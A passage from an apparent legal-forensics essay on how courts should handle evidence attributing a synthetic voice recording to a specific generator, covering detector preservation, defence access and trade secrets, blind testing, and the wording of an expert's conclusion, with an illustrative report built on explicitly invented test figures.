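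The developer should therefore keep a working copy of the generator and the detector, record their file hashes, and store a set of test clips with their original scores. If the preserved detector later gives the clips different scores, something has changed. Investigators who can't make the developer do this should at least generate thousands of samples while that version of the generator is still available.

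Access also costs money. Dashti (2026) points out in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that forensic testing may require original files, platform records, special software and expert witnesses, which a prosecutor can often afford but a defence team often can't. Dashti writes about the International Criminal Court, whose statute forbids placing any burden of rebuttal on the accused. Dashti thinks the court could ask the defence for a specific reason to doubt an item without making the defence prove it false. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor should not argue that the match must be right because Mr Hale has not named another generator.

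### Trade secrets and detection methods

Developers have two reasons to resist giving the defence access, and the first is commercial. American courts have disagreed about this in cases involving software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In People v. Superior Court (Chubbs) (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of one program's source code. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the same program's code to the defence under a protective order. The New Jersey approach seems fairer, because a protective order can keep the code from competitors, and nothing else can fully replace the defence's chance to check it for mistakes.

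The second reason is security, and here the developer has a stronger case. Someone with the secret key to a text watermark could forge or remove it efficiently. Even without the key, someone who can query a detector without limit can keep editing a text until the detector no longer flags it. Disclosure in one case could weaken the detector in every later case, and a protective order would do little to help once the key had leaked.

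Much of the testing doesn't require the key. The defence could prepare several hundred sealed samples, some from Corvid 2.1 and some from other generators, and a neutral expert could watch the developer run them through the preserved detector. If the detector wrongly accepted none of 300 clips from other generators, its false-positive rate would probably be below 1%. The court would learn more about the detector's reliability from this test than from the source code. The test might still miss a rare fault that an expert could find in the code, so an independent expert should be able to inspect the code on the developer's premises if the blind test gives odd results.

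If a developer refuses all of this, the prosecution can leave the detector out and rely on the developer's logs. These are usually better evidence, and showing the relevant entries to the defence reveals little about how detection works. If there are no logs and the case depends entirely on the secret detector, the court should exclude its result, because a defendant can't challenge an error rate that only the accuser can measure.

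### Wording the conclusion

The conclusion should state the question, the alternatives, how the investigators found the candidate, and the strength of the evidence with the error rates behind it. It should avoid "conclusive match" and unexplained figures such as "99% likelihood". It should also avoid "consistent with Corvid 2.1", because the clip may be equally consistent with a hundred other generators. Many European laboratories also express the likelihood ratio in words, and on their usual scale a ratio between 10 and 100 is "moderate support".

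With invented test results, a report on the councillor's clip might read as follows.

> The police asked me whether Corvid 2.1 generated the 30-second recording that the councillor received. I tested the recording against 200 generators in random order. After I had finished, the police told me that Corvid 2.1 had come first in their own search of the same 200. The recording passed the tests for Corvid 2.1 and Corvid 2.0 and failed the other 198. To measure the accuracy of the Corvid 2.1 test, I ran it on clips with the same words and a similar voice, sent through the same messaging app. It accepted 900 of 1,000 clips from Corvid 2.1, 800 of 1,000 from Corvid 2.0, and 10 of 1,000 from unrelated generators. A pass is therefore about 90 times as probable if Corvid 2.1 made the recording as if an unrelated generator did, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 190 because I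 tested a limited number of clips. This is moderate support for Corvid 2.1 over an unrelated generator. A pass is only about 1.1 times as probable if Corvid 2.1 made the recording as if Corvid 2.0 did, so the test does not usefully distinguish the two versions. I cannot say how probable it is that Corvid 2.1 made the recording, because that also depends on evidence I have not considered. I did not test private or modified copies of Corvid, which might pass the same test. My results do not show which account or person requested the recording, or why. I have kept the original file, all the samples and scores, and working copies of the software. The defence may examine them and run its own tests.
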